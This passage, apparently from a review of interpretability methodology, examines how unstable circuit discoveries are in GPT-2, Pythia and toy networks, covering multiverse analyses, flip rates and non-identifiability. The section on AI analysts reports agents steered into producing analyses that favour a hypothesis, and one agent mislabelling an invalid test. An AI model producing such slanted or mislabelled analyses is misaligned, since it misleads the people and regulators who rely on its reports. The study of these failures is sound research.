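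The test of CEAP compared circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. The circuits overlapped more across samples than EAP-IG's did, or about as much. The paper gives no overall figure for the gain, and CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. CEAP looks like a worthwhile improvement to the estimator, but it doesn't appear to make circuits fully stable.

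CEAP does not reduce the variance in circuits that comes from rephrasing prompts. Wu and colleagues attribute this variance to the network itself. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

They also evaluated one prompt with a circuit from another. On "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With the prompt's own circuit, the margin was 0.07. With a circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and", which also tests verb agreement, the margin was −0.22, meaning the wrong form was more probable. Averaging over both templates may therefore produce a circuit that doesn't describe either one.

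Wu and colleagues consider sample-wise variance mostly harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_full|

where Q is the change in the output measure between the corrupt and clean prompts. If Q_full is 0.01 and Q_circuit is 0.05, U is 4, although the outputs differ by only 0.04. If the values are 0.5 and 0.4, U is 0.2, although the difference is larger. In their data, the extreme values of U came mainly from prompts where Q_full was close to zero, even when every prompt had its own circuit.

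This explains the enormous percentages that Miller and colleagues found, and is a good reason to average before dividing. But they also found that the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few extreme prompts would hardly affect that range, so some of the variation probably reflects real failures of the circuit.

### Separating noise from the choice of question

The sources of variation need different responses:

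| What changed | Why the circuit changes | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of prompts from one template | Sampling error | Use more prompts |
| Gradient approximation | Estimation error | Use a better estimator, or patch exactly |
| Which borderline edges pass | The threshold magnifies small errors | Report how often each edge appears |
| Template | The network may use other edges | Report a circuit for each template |
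| Replacement value | The test removes different information | State what the circuit has to explain |
| Output measure | It rewards different effects | Choose it to fit the claim |

Larger samples reduce only the sampling error, not a mistake that EAP makes on every prompt.

An analyst can check whether circuits differ because of noise or because the settings measure different things by comparing overlap within each setting with overlap between settings. Suppose circuits from new samples overlap by 0.95 whether the analyst ablates with zeros or with averages, but a circuit from one setting overlaps with a circuit from the other by only 0.30. In that case, more data will not close the gap. If the overlap within each setting is also about 0.30, the analyst cannot tell from the comparison whether the ablation matters. Méloux and colleagues' Llama circuits for Greater-Than and indirect object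 identification are close to this case, with low overlap even within a setting.

A unique circuit may exist even when overlap is low. Méloux and colleagues measured instability, which they distinguish from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data could not single out one circuit.

They recommend that any report of a circuit include the mean Jaccard index between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples, together with the variation in the circuit error. They also recommend justifying the settings and, ideally, checking how the circuit changes with them. Finally, they recommend testing interventions of different strengths. When they corrupted GPT-2 small's input with random noise, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2, so a circuit found at one level may not hold at another.

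The paper tentatively proposes a minimum Jaccard index of 0.8 for a stable circuit, but only one of the eight combinations in its own bootstrap results meets it, and that circuit has a single edge. The minimum is also much stricter for small circuits, because replacing one edge lowers the index to 5/7 (0.71) in a circuit of six edges but only to 0.99 in a circuit of 200.

An analyst can also raise the index by reporting fewer components. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the discovery procedure on 1,000 random subsets of the data, includes a component only if it appears often enough, and leaves borderline components undecided. In image classifiers, this produced highly similar circuits across 40 random seeds. Leaving B, C and D undecided in the four-edge example would give a perfectly stable circuit, {A}, but the analyst would still have to test whether A alone can reproduce the behaviour.

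## Multiverse and specification-curve analysis of interpretability claims

Changing one setting at a time can miss effects that appear only when two settings change together. With seven choices and three options for each, there are 2,187 specifications, but an analyst who starts from a default and varies one choice at a time tries only 15. The sensitivity studies described so far mostly compare circuits that differ in one or two settings, as Méloux and colleagues did. Psychologists developed methods for running all the combinations after they realised how much their results depended on choices that nobody reported.

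### Undisclosed flexibility

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall the kind of finding they had stopped believing, though they did not suspect fraud. A study with 14 participants per group, for example, would report that people pay more for a chocolate bar displayed at a 45° angle, but only if they score below the median on a personality scale. Simmons and colleagues' best guess was that researchers ran many analyses on the same data and reported the significant ones, a practice they later named p-hacking. The scan of the dead salmon produced false positives for much the same reason.

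An analyst can run into the same problem with only one test. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken use the term "garden of forking paths" for cases where a researcher runs a single analysis but would have chosen a different one if the data had looked different. Suppose an interpretability researcher replaces an attention head's output with zeros, sees a large effect and reports it. If the effect had been small, the researcher might have decided that zeros were a poor replacement and tried the head's average output instead. Either decision is easy to defend, but this flexibility gives the researcher two chances to find a large effect.

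### Running every defensible analysis

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed running the same analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce, to find out how fragile a result is and which choices it depends on (*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, 2016).

Steegen and colleagues use the example of a published study of 275 women, which reported that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and in women in relationships (p = 0.012). The original researchers had to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile, how to estimate the next period, whether a woman who is "dating" is single, and whom to exclude. Steegen and colleagues listed the alternatives, taking many of them from the same researchers' other papers. This gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 (6%)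 gave a significant result, which is about how often a single test would give one if there were no effect.

### Reading a specification curve

*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) added a way to display the results and a way to test them jointly. The upper panel of the plot shows the estimates from all specifications, sorted from smallest to largest. The lower panel marks, under each estimate, the choices that produced it.

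The same layout works for a head in GPT-2 small. In this invented example, an analyst measures how far the logit difference falls when the head is ablated, using two replacement values, two prompt templates and two rules for which token positions to ablate:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
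| Replacement | average | average | average | average | zero | zero | zero | zero |
| Template | A | B | B | A | B | A | A | B |
| Positions | all | some | all | some | some | all | some | all |

The estimates alone look fragile, since only five of the eight specifications give a positive effect. The lower rows show that every large effect comes from ablation with zeros. The choice of template and position barely matters, as each option appears along the whole curve. No specification gives an effect close to the median of 0.5. A reader who knows that ablation with zeros also removes grammatical information would conclude that the head probably carries that kind of information and does little to choose between the names.

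For the joint test, Method Atlas' *Specification curve* describes a permutation procedure:

1. Shuffle the variable that is supposed to have the effect, so that any real effect disappears.
2. Run every specification on the shuffled data and record a summary, such as the median estimate.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often the shuffled data give a summary at least as extreme as the real one, and turn the count into a p-value as in the tests against random networks.

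Heavy overlap between specifications does not invalidate the test, because they overlap in the same way in every shuffle. Simonsohn and colleagues analysed three published findings and found one robust, one weak and one not robust at all. For a claim about a network, the natural replacement for shuffling is to run every specification on networks with random weights.

Real curves are harder to read than this one. A well-known example tests whether hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and the result depends on choices such as which outliers to remove. The analysis has 1,728 specifications, of which Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only 250. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, find it hard to match estimates to choices even with 144 specifications. They propose using a decision tree instead, pruned to the most influential choices. The tree can also show that a choice matters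 only in combination with another.

### Mahale's sweep over circuits

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint from August 2026, applies the multiverse approach to circuits. Its motivation is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach their decisions. A circuit is an obvious kind of evidence to offer, so Mahale asked whether two competent analysts, given the same model and software, would produce the same explanation for that documentation.

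The study went as follows:

1. Mahale fixed the options for each of the seven choices, all from published implementations.
2. Mahale preregistered the study, which means recording the plan and predictions before running it.
3. Crossing all the options gave 15,840 specifications for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.
4. A fixed rule set the size of each circuit, anywhere from 10 to 10,000 edges. Only 7,561 specifications produced a claim, and Mahale discarded the rest.
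5. A program, the claim map, turned each circuit into a structured statement that covered, among other things, which band of layers the circuit occupies and how large it is.
6. Mahale compared the statements across all pairs of specifications.

The claim map always gives the same statement for the same circuit. If a language model had written the statements, some of the differences between them could have come from its wording.

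Two numbers summarise the comparison. If N specifications produce claims and n_c of them produce claim c, the flip rate F is the share of pairs that disagree, and the modal share π* is the share of specifications that give the most common claim:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

π* = max n_c / N

Suppose six of ten specifications produce the claim "early layers" and four produce "late layers". Of the 45 pairs of specifications, 6 × 4 = 24 disagree, so F = 24/45 = 0.53. The modal share is 6/10 = 0.60.

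| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Pairs that use the same metric | 59.4% |
| Pairs with circuits of the same size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |

Only 41.1% of the specifications produced the most common claim. The metric was the most influential of the seven choices, but standardising it still left more than half of the pairs in disagreement.

### The effect of circuit size

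The drop from 73.2% to 27.1% shows how much of the headline figure comes from circuit size. The rule chose the smallest size (10 edges) in 2,492 cases and the largest (10,000 edges) in 2,067. About 18% of all pairs therefore compare a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, and their claims will differ in the size they mention even if nothing else does. Mahale acknowledges this and warns that any sweep whose specifications select objects of different sizes has the same problem.

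Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones. Over all sizes together, the random circuits looked more stable, but this too was an effect of size. At the same level of detail in the claims, with size held fixed, the flip rate was 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random ones. The breakdown for some of the sizes helps to interpret these averages:

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
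|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

A random draw of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, so it always produces the same claim. This makes the comparison with random circuits uninformative for large circuits. The comparison is fair for circuits of up to 200 edges, and the discovered circuits did clearly better at all five sizes in that range, so the discovery methods evidently respond to something in the network.

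However, the discovered circuits are less stable than the 27% flip rate suggests. All the specifications that chose 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the same claim, and pairs of these circuits make up about 40% of all same-size pairs. Without them, the flip rate at fixed size rises from 27% to 45%, so two analysts who report circuits of the same moderate size would disagree nearly half the time.

### How much weight the study can bear

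Mahale's study is a single-author preprint covering one model and one task. Larger models have more layers and components, which could make claims more or less stable. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m, with a reduced grid of 924 cells and criteria for a failed replication. Mahale reports not having run the replication yet and gives no results for a second task.

The discarded specifications are a more serious concern, because they make up 52.3% of the grid and some metrics lost many more than others. Both F and π* count specifications, so metrics with more remaining specifications have more influence on them. If the discarded specifications had produced claims, the flip rate could have been higher or lower. One of the seven search objectives in the software did not run on this task, although the task is the software's standard example.

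One of the preregistered findings also depends on size. Mahale predicted that the claims would differ more than the circuits' behaviour, by at least 10 percentage points. Pairs of circuits gave different verdicts on 40% of prompts, 33 points below the flip rate for claims. But with size held fixed, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes, and negative at five of those six. Mahale reports both results and has published a script that recalculates the main figures from the raw data.

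Adding specifications can lower the flip rate, even though it can't reduce the number of different claims. If ten more specifications in the example above all gave "early layers", F would fall from 0.53 to 64/190, or 0.34. So Mahale can't conclude that the flip rate is a lower bound just because the software lacks at least one defensible kind of ablation.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation, so if two specifications lead to conflicting claims about structure, both claims may describe the same mechanism.

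### The filability criterion

Mahale turns the method into a test that a company could apply before filing a claim with a regulator:

1. Declare the choices and options that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish the claim map as deterministic code.
3. Calculate F and π* over all the specifications.
4. File the claim only if π* ≥ 1 − α, where α is the tolerated share of specifications that disagree.
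5. Report both numbers, how many specifications were discarded for each option, and separate results for any groups that were pooled.

With a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of specifications would have to give the same claim. The most common claim about GPT-2 small, which 41.1% of specifications give, would pass only if the tolerance were raised to 59%. A claim that just meets the 95% standard would still have a flip rate of nearly 10%, because either of two randomly drawn specifications could be one that gives a different claim.

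Mahale considers it an advantage that the regulator does not have to decide which analytic choice is correct. But the company chooses which specifications to declare, and it benefits from declaring few. In the example with six "early" claims and four "late" ones, a company that declared only the six specifications that gave "early" would report a modal share of 100%. Requiring a citation for each option prevents the company from padding the list with invented options, but not from leaving options out, so somebody would still have to check that the list is complete.

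A claim can also pass because it has almost no content. The 10,000-edge circuits agreed perfectly, but so do random circuits of that size. The criterion would be stronger if it also required the claim to be more stable than claims from random circuits of the same size. Mahale made this comparison but did not include it in the five steps.

### Who decides which specifications count

Simonsohn and colleagues want every specification to be theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, but competent people disagree about which specifications qualify. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What’s a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three data sets about teenagers and digital technology. The first team concluded that any association with well-being is small. The second doubted some of the first team's choices, made its own list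 of specifications and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media.

Adding specifications as a precaution can make the result worse. Linde and colleagues discuss a multiverse analysis of 3.6 billion specifications that seemed to show that findings in political science are not robust. A critic objected that many of the specifications violated the assumptions of regression analysis. Removing most of the unjustified specifications made the estimates more stable.

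Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when alternative analysis choices are arbitrary. As Rohrer and colleagues summarise it, their framework sorts options into those that are equivalent, those known not to be, and those the researcher is unsure about. Options that measure different effects belong to the second group, and mixing them adds uncertainty about which question is being asked to uncertainty about the answer. In interpretability, zero ablation and mean ablation are a clear example, as are two metrics that reward different effects.

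Mahale's rule of accepting any option from a published implementation is transparent and easy to check, but publication does not make an option right for a given question. Rohrer and colleagues distinguish between uses of a multiverse. A multiverse meant to criticise a practice can reasonably include analyses that answer different questions, as long as researchers might plausibly choose any of them. Mahale's study is strong evidence for such a criticism, since a company could file any of these claims and cite a paper in support. It is weaker evidence about uncertainty in the mechanism itself, because an analyst with a precise question would reject some of the specifications in advance.

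*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (Heyman et al., 2025) suggests letting independent raters decide which options are defensible, because an analyst can still add or omit options selectively. Raters who did not know what claim each option produces could also judge the options in circuit analyses. They would be less useful if the whole field shared a bad habit, such as testing one task with similar templates.

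### Why specifications are not votes

A modal share of 60% does not mean the claim has a 60% chance of being true, because specifications are not random draws from a population of correct analyses, and many are nearly identical. Rohrer and colleagues, following earlier work on how to display multiverses, call this misreading an "illusion of probability".

Suppose the six specifications that gave "early layers" come from two methods, each run with three almost identical thresholds, while the four that gave "late layers" come from four different methods. Counting each method once leaves two for "early" and four for "late". The flip rate is still 0.53 (8 of 15 pairs), but the most common claim is now "late", with a share of 0.67. The most common claim therefore depends on how many thresholds the analyst ran for each method.

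Mahale's grid used five random seeds to select prompts, so its 15,840 specifications are 3,168 combinations of the other choices, each repeated on five samples of prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the flip rate, 72.5% to 73.8%, is narrow because the grid is large. It doesn't include uncertainty about whether a different set of choices, task or model would give a similar figure.

Researchers can also use a sweep to build a circuit. Parekh's *The Parliament in the Model* gives every edge a stability score, the share of configurations in which it appears. But an edge that one family of methods favours will get a high score if the sweep includes many members of that family.

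The alternative is to treat every claim that appears in a justified specification as possible, regardless of how often it appears. This avoids the illusion, but a single eccentric specification can then leave the question open. Rohrer and colleagues recognise that few readers like this approach. A workable compromise is to report results separately for each option of the influential choices. For the invented head in the table, this would mean reporting an effect of about 1.1 with zeros and about 0 with averages.

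### Sweeps run by AI analysts

Instead of planning a grid of analyses, researchers can give many teams the same data. This is slow and expensive with human teams, but AI agents can now do the work. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used four language models to run 4,946 analyses of three data sets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Another AI checked each run for hallucinated results and other failures, and 67% passed. Agents whose runs passed often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, as human teams do.

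Bertran and colleagues also found that instructions could steer the agents. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. The AI auditor rejected many of the more aggressive analyses but did not remove the difference. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible had a modest effect. A company that wanted a particular claim about its model could therefore p-hack at very low cost by using agents to find a defensible-looking analysis that produces the claim.

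In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents ten years of stock-market data and six hypotheses. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study it imitated took the equivalent of 27 years of work. But the agents explored a narrower range of methods than the human teams. All 150 fitted a trend line by least squares, and none used the approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen. Methods also differed by model, with 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet measuring market efficiency by autocorrelation and every agent running on Claude Opus using variance ratios.

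Written reviews by other agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it within each type of measure, but apparently through imitation, and agreement reached that way has no value as evidence. On trading volume, most agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and most that had used shares switched to dollars.

Gao and Xiao therefore stopped asking agents for independent analyses. In their second design, one agent lists the possible choices for a published study, another rejects the invalid ones before any estimates exist, a third writes code for the combinations of the remaining choices, and a fourth checks that code. Applied to ten published papers, this cost between $28 and $96 per paper. The direction of the published effect usually held across the valid specifications, but its statistical significance often did not.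 The checks were necessary because one agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, which would have produced plausible numbers.

Judging the options is now harder than generating them. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) argue that a fixed list of choices hides some of the variation. They note that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs fell outside the list used to classify them. They instead extract the choices from the agents' code and leave people to decide which are acceptable.

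These three studies concern ordinary data sets. An economist usually has to work with the data that exist, but an interpretability researcher can test a circuit further by rerunning the network with a new intervention. Mahale's sweep was limited to what one software library implements, so agents could extend it by writing code for the missing ablations or for new prompt templates. But they would probably favour the most common methods in the literature, and a larger grid of those methods would repeat any errors the methods share.

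## What lasting disagreement between sound methods means

A sweep can show how often careful analyses of a network disagree, but not why. Some disagreements disappear when analysts test more prompts. Others last because several explanations fit all the measurements, and more measurements of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

### Four sources of disagreement

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network. It has to answer questions such as what the network would output if someone switched off a certain head. The expected error of an explanation e is

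L(e) = E[D(q(N), S_e(q))]

where q is a question drawn from a distribution that the analyst chooses, q(N) is the network's answer, S_e(q) is the explanation's answer, and D measures the difference. The analyst also chooses which explanations to consider, for instance all subsets of the network's edges. Disagreement can then arise in four ways:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
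| Estimation error | The analyst estimates L from too little data | Borderline edges enter or leave a circuit with each new sample of prompts | More prompts and seeds, corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation considered has a large error | Separate scores for two features whose effects multiply | Consider a richer class of explanations |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations share the lowest error | Two redundant paths, each sufficient for the output | Ask further questions, or report all the explanations |
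| Mismatch between measure and claim | L concerns something other than the claim | A probe finds sentiment in a layer, and the analyst concludes that the network computes it there | Measure what the claim is about, or weaken the claim |

Misspecification occurs, for example, when a sum of separate effects is fitted to f = x₁x₂, where each input is 0 or 1. The best fit is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 on all four inputs. Methods that must score each feature separately will approximate the interaction in different ways, and more data won't help any of them. Adding an interaction term removes the error.

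Low overlap between circuits is therefore not enough to diagnose non-identifiability. Non-identifiability is only at issue when the explanations fit well and keep fitting well as the data grow, which excludes the unfaithful Llama circuits in the bootstrap study of EAP-IG.

Non-identifiability has two causes. The first is underspecification, where many models fit the same observations. It mainly affects probes, attributions and sparse autoencoders. For example, researchers have altered images so that a network's output stays the same while the attribution map changes arbitrarily. The usual remedy is to restrict the explanations, for instance by allowing only linear probes. The second cause is overdetermination, a property of the network in which several paths are each sufficient for the behaviour, as when backup heads take over from disabled ones. It mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery,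 and the remedy is an intervention that separates the paths.

### Two paths to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the smallest case of overdetermination. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. The analyst ablates a unit by setting it to 0.

The circuit X → A → Y is perfect because, with B at 0, Y equals A, which equals X. The circuit X → B → Y is perfect for the same reason. The two circuits share no edge, so their Jaccard index is 0.

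The usual extra criteria do not single out one circuit. Switching off either A or B alone changes nothing, so neither counts as necessary. A preference for small circuits rules out the circuit with both paths but leaves the other two tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

A new kind of question breaks the tie. Let X be 0, and force one of the units to 1:

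| | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| Circuit with B only | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with only A gets the last column wrong because forcing B has no effect in a circuit that omits B. Only the circuit with both paths is correct on every question, and the preference for small circuits had excluded it.

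As long as some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. Here we knew which units to force, but in a large network, redundant paths may operate only on certain prompts, and finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used brute force to measure how common such ties are. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for them to list and check every candidate explanation.

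They followed two strategies that researchers also use on larger networks. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its neurons compute. The other is to start from an algorithm, look for neurons that implement it, and use interventions to check the match.

For XOR, the circuit-first strategy produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations. The algorithm-first strategy produced 159 minimal mappings between algorithms and neurons. These numbers grew with network size. A test on handwritten digits found 3,209 circuits.

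An invented network for XOR shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = A + B and h₂ = max(0, A + B − 0.5), and its output is 3h₁ − 4h₂:

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One true | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both true | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

An analyst who counts any h₁ above 0 as "true" and only the highest value of h₂ as "true" will conclude that h₁ computes OR and h₂ computes AND. With the opposite cut-offs, h₁ computes AND and h₂ computes OR. Both readings give XOR as "OR but not AND", and both fit every row.

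An intervention can distinguish the two readings. Suppose we replace h₂ in the case with one true input by its value from the case with no true inputs, which is 0. The output becomes 3, which is still on the "true" side. If h₂ were OR, the output should have become false, so the reading with h₂ as AND is better.

Interventions of this kind would probably eliminate many of the 45,500 combinations, but interventional tests didn't leave a unique answer, since the 159 mappings had already passed them. The raw counts may overstate the problem if some explanations differ only trivially, for example by exchanging the labels "true" and "false". *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) examines when functionally equivalent circuits arise.

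### Different circuits, one mechanism

A more hopeful reading is that the different circuits all describe one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task, in which the model has to continue a prompt like "A B C D … A B C" with D. They drew the tokens either from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture weighted by frequency. They ran ACDC on three samples for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

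Circuits from different bands overlapped only 0.013 to 0.032 less than circuits from new samples of the same band. The circuits had looked specialised because the mean Jaccard index between circuits from different bands fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest, and because rare tokens had larger circuits in the four larger models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differing edges had different functions by starting with the edges found in all five conditions and adding those found in only one. The accuracy gain on the other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the condition the added edges came from. To check that this test could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised pairing after another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of the models.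 In those models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This is good evidence that the models don't have separate copying mechanisms for rare and common tokens. The evidence that different circuits are the same mechanism is weaker. In models above 70 million parameters, the circuit of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing from the circuit of edges common to all five. The two-path network would pass this test too. If five searches each return path A or path B, at least three will return the same one, so the majority circuit will be perfect even when the searches found different paths.

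A stricter test keeps only the edges that appear in all five conditions. These edges alone recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. We would expect this if the larger model had more alternative routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues also suspect redundancy, but note that showing the model itself contains parallel routes would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

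They also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. But they report results for the most successful layer, which was the last one in two of these models. By that layer the network has already computed the answer, so the copy would transfer it regardless of which mechanism had produced it.

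The best evidence for a single mechanism comes from the attention heads. Copying in these models relies on heads that record which token came before each position, and on induction heads, which use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Both kinds are concentrated in the core common to all conditions, and in the 1-billion-parameter model that core contains every head classed as an induction head. The circuits therefore seem to share an algorithm and its main heads while differing in many connections.

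### What near-zero kappa shows

Mahale considered this reading and rejected it for GPT-2 small. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a sequence | Indirect object identification |
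| What varied | Token frequency and sample | Seven analytic choices |
| Search method | ACDC, one threshold per model | Gradient-based methods, many circuit sizes |
| Mean Jaccard index | 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model | 0.14 |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 88–96% on average in the four larger models | 51–95%, depending on size |
| Raw agreement on prompts | 78–93% in the same models | 60% |

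Most of the apparent conflict between the raw agreement rates could come from differences in accuracy. Two circuits that are each right on 88% of prompts, and err independently, agree on 79% of them. At 96% accuracy, they agree on 92%. Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement close to these levels, so kappa could be low for their circuits as well.

Low kappa is also weak evidence of different mechanisms. When circuits are accurate, kappa depends on whether their few errors coincide. Two circuits could share all their important heads and still fail on different prompts because they lack different minor edges. In the two-path network, both circuits are always right, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined.

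The inaccurate circuits are a more basic problem. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten edges, and the lowest accuracy at any size is 51%. If accuracy means how often a circuit scores the correct name above the other one, guessing would give 50%. Circuits at that level don't perform the task, so their disagreement is weak evidence about how GPT-2 small performs it.

The search method may have contributed. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran EAP-IG at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, the EAP-IG circuits for the four larger models were right only 2–15% of the time. They think ranking edges one by one can select edges that do not connect into a working path.

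Circuits that perform the task poorly cannot explain all of Mahale's result, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at the most accurate circuit sizes. But the result doesn't refute the hopeful reading. A better test would keep only the circuits from the sweep that perform the task well, then check whether adding edges found under one specification improves circuits found under another.

### Agreement that came from breaking ties

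If circuits differ in their connections but share their heads, it is tempting to compare only the heads. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how this can go wrong. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They then compared circuits from an ordinary network with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. These are two different networks, so their circuits may really differ, but the comparison rule alone changed the result:

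| Ten highest-scoring items compared | Jaccard index, correct predictions | Jaccard index, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, ties broken by list order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Groups of connections, random baseline | 0.155 | 0.137 |

Many heads had exactly the same score. If 100 heads tie for ten places, choosing by list order selects the same ten heads in both networks, for an index of 1. Random selections would share one head on average, for an index of about 0.05. Most of the 0.666 therefore comes from how the heads are numbered. In a separate analysis without ties, Sheng and Fu found a head overlap of 0.006, against 0.005 by chance.

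Repeating the extraction on a single network gave an index of 0.78 to 0.80 for groups of connections. The random baseline for the sparse network was 0.75 to 0.77, so these scores are not evidence of strong stability.

### Three ways to respond

A realist holds that the network implements one particular algorithm and that analysts have not yet found it. The two-path network supports this view, since a correct circuit existed and forcing each unit in turn identified it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a realist needs evidence that singles out one algorithm, though it does not reject realism. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have not provided such evidence, even with interventions.

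Another response is that only what the good explanations share is real, much as Levins looked for truth where independent models overlapped. This would be the two-step algorithm and its heads for the copying task, and the subspace that the latents have in common for unstable autoencoder latents. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study the related problem of how to determine whether two models share an interpretation.

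A vague enough description will fit almost anything. In the sweep of GPT-2 small, even random circuits of 10,000 edges all led to the same claim. Keeping only the edges that circuits share can also discard the right answer. In the two-path network, the two perfect circuits share no edges, and the correct circuit is their union.

Pragmatists judge explanations by what people can do with them. For an engineer who wants a smaller network with the same output, "A carries the answer" is a good explanation, because the engineer can delete B. Someone who wants to stop the behaviour would fail by relying on that explanation, because they have to cut both paths. The best explanation depends on the purpose, but whether an explanation serves a given purpose is a fact about the network.

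Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic standard, and compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make the same predictions. The comparison fits only explanations that predict the same result for every possible intervention. The circuits through A and B predict different results when someone forces a unit to 1, so they are competing explanations, unlike the two formulations.

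Pragmatism has a weakness too, because an analyst can pick the purpose that suits a favoured explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatist side but can only require analysts to declare the purpose they chose. Its approach still seems the most workable, because it also allows for the realist's aim. An analyst who wants an explanation to predict the result of every intervention can declare that as the purpose, and then has to show that only one explanation does so.

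### Fragile truths and robust errors

Agreement between repeated runs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a true conclusion. Suppose a search of the two-path network returns A or B at random. Repeated runs will agree half the time, for a mean Jaccard index of 0.5, which fails the proposed standard of 0.8 even though "A carries the answer" is true. If the search instead removes edges one at a time, as ACDC does, and always tests A's path first, every run on every sample of prompts will return B. The index will be a perfect 1, but an analyst who concludes that A plays no part will be wrong.

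In the copying circuits, 87–93% of the edges that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in only one condition appeared in just one of three searches. Adding these unstable edges to the common core nevertheless raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 to 3. The structural difference between frequency bands was statistically reliable in all five models, but it would have been a mistake to infer from it that rare and common tokens have separate mechanisms.

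## Deciding whether to accept a finding

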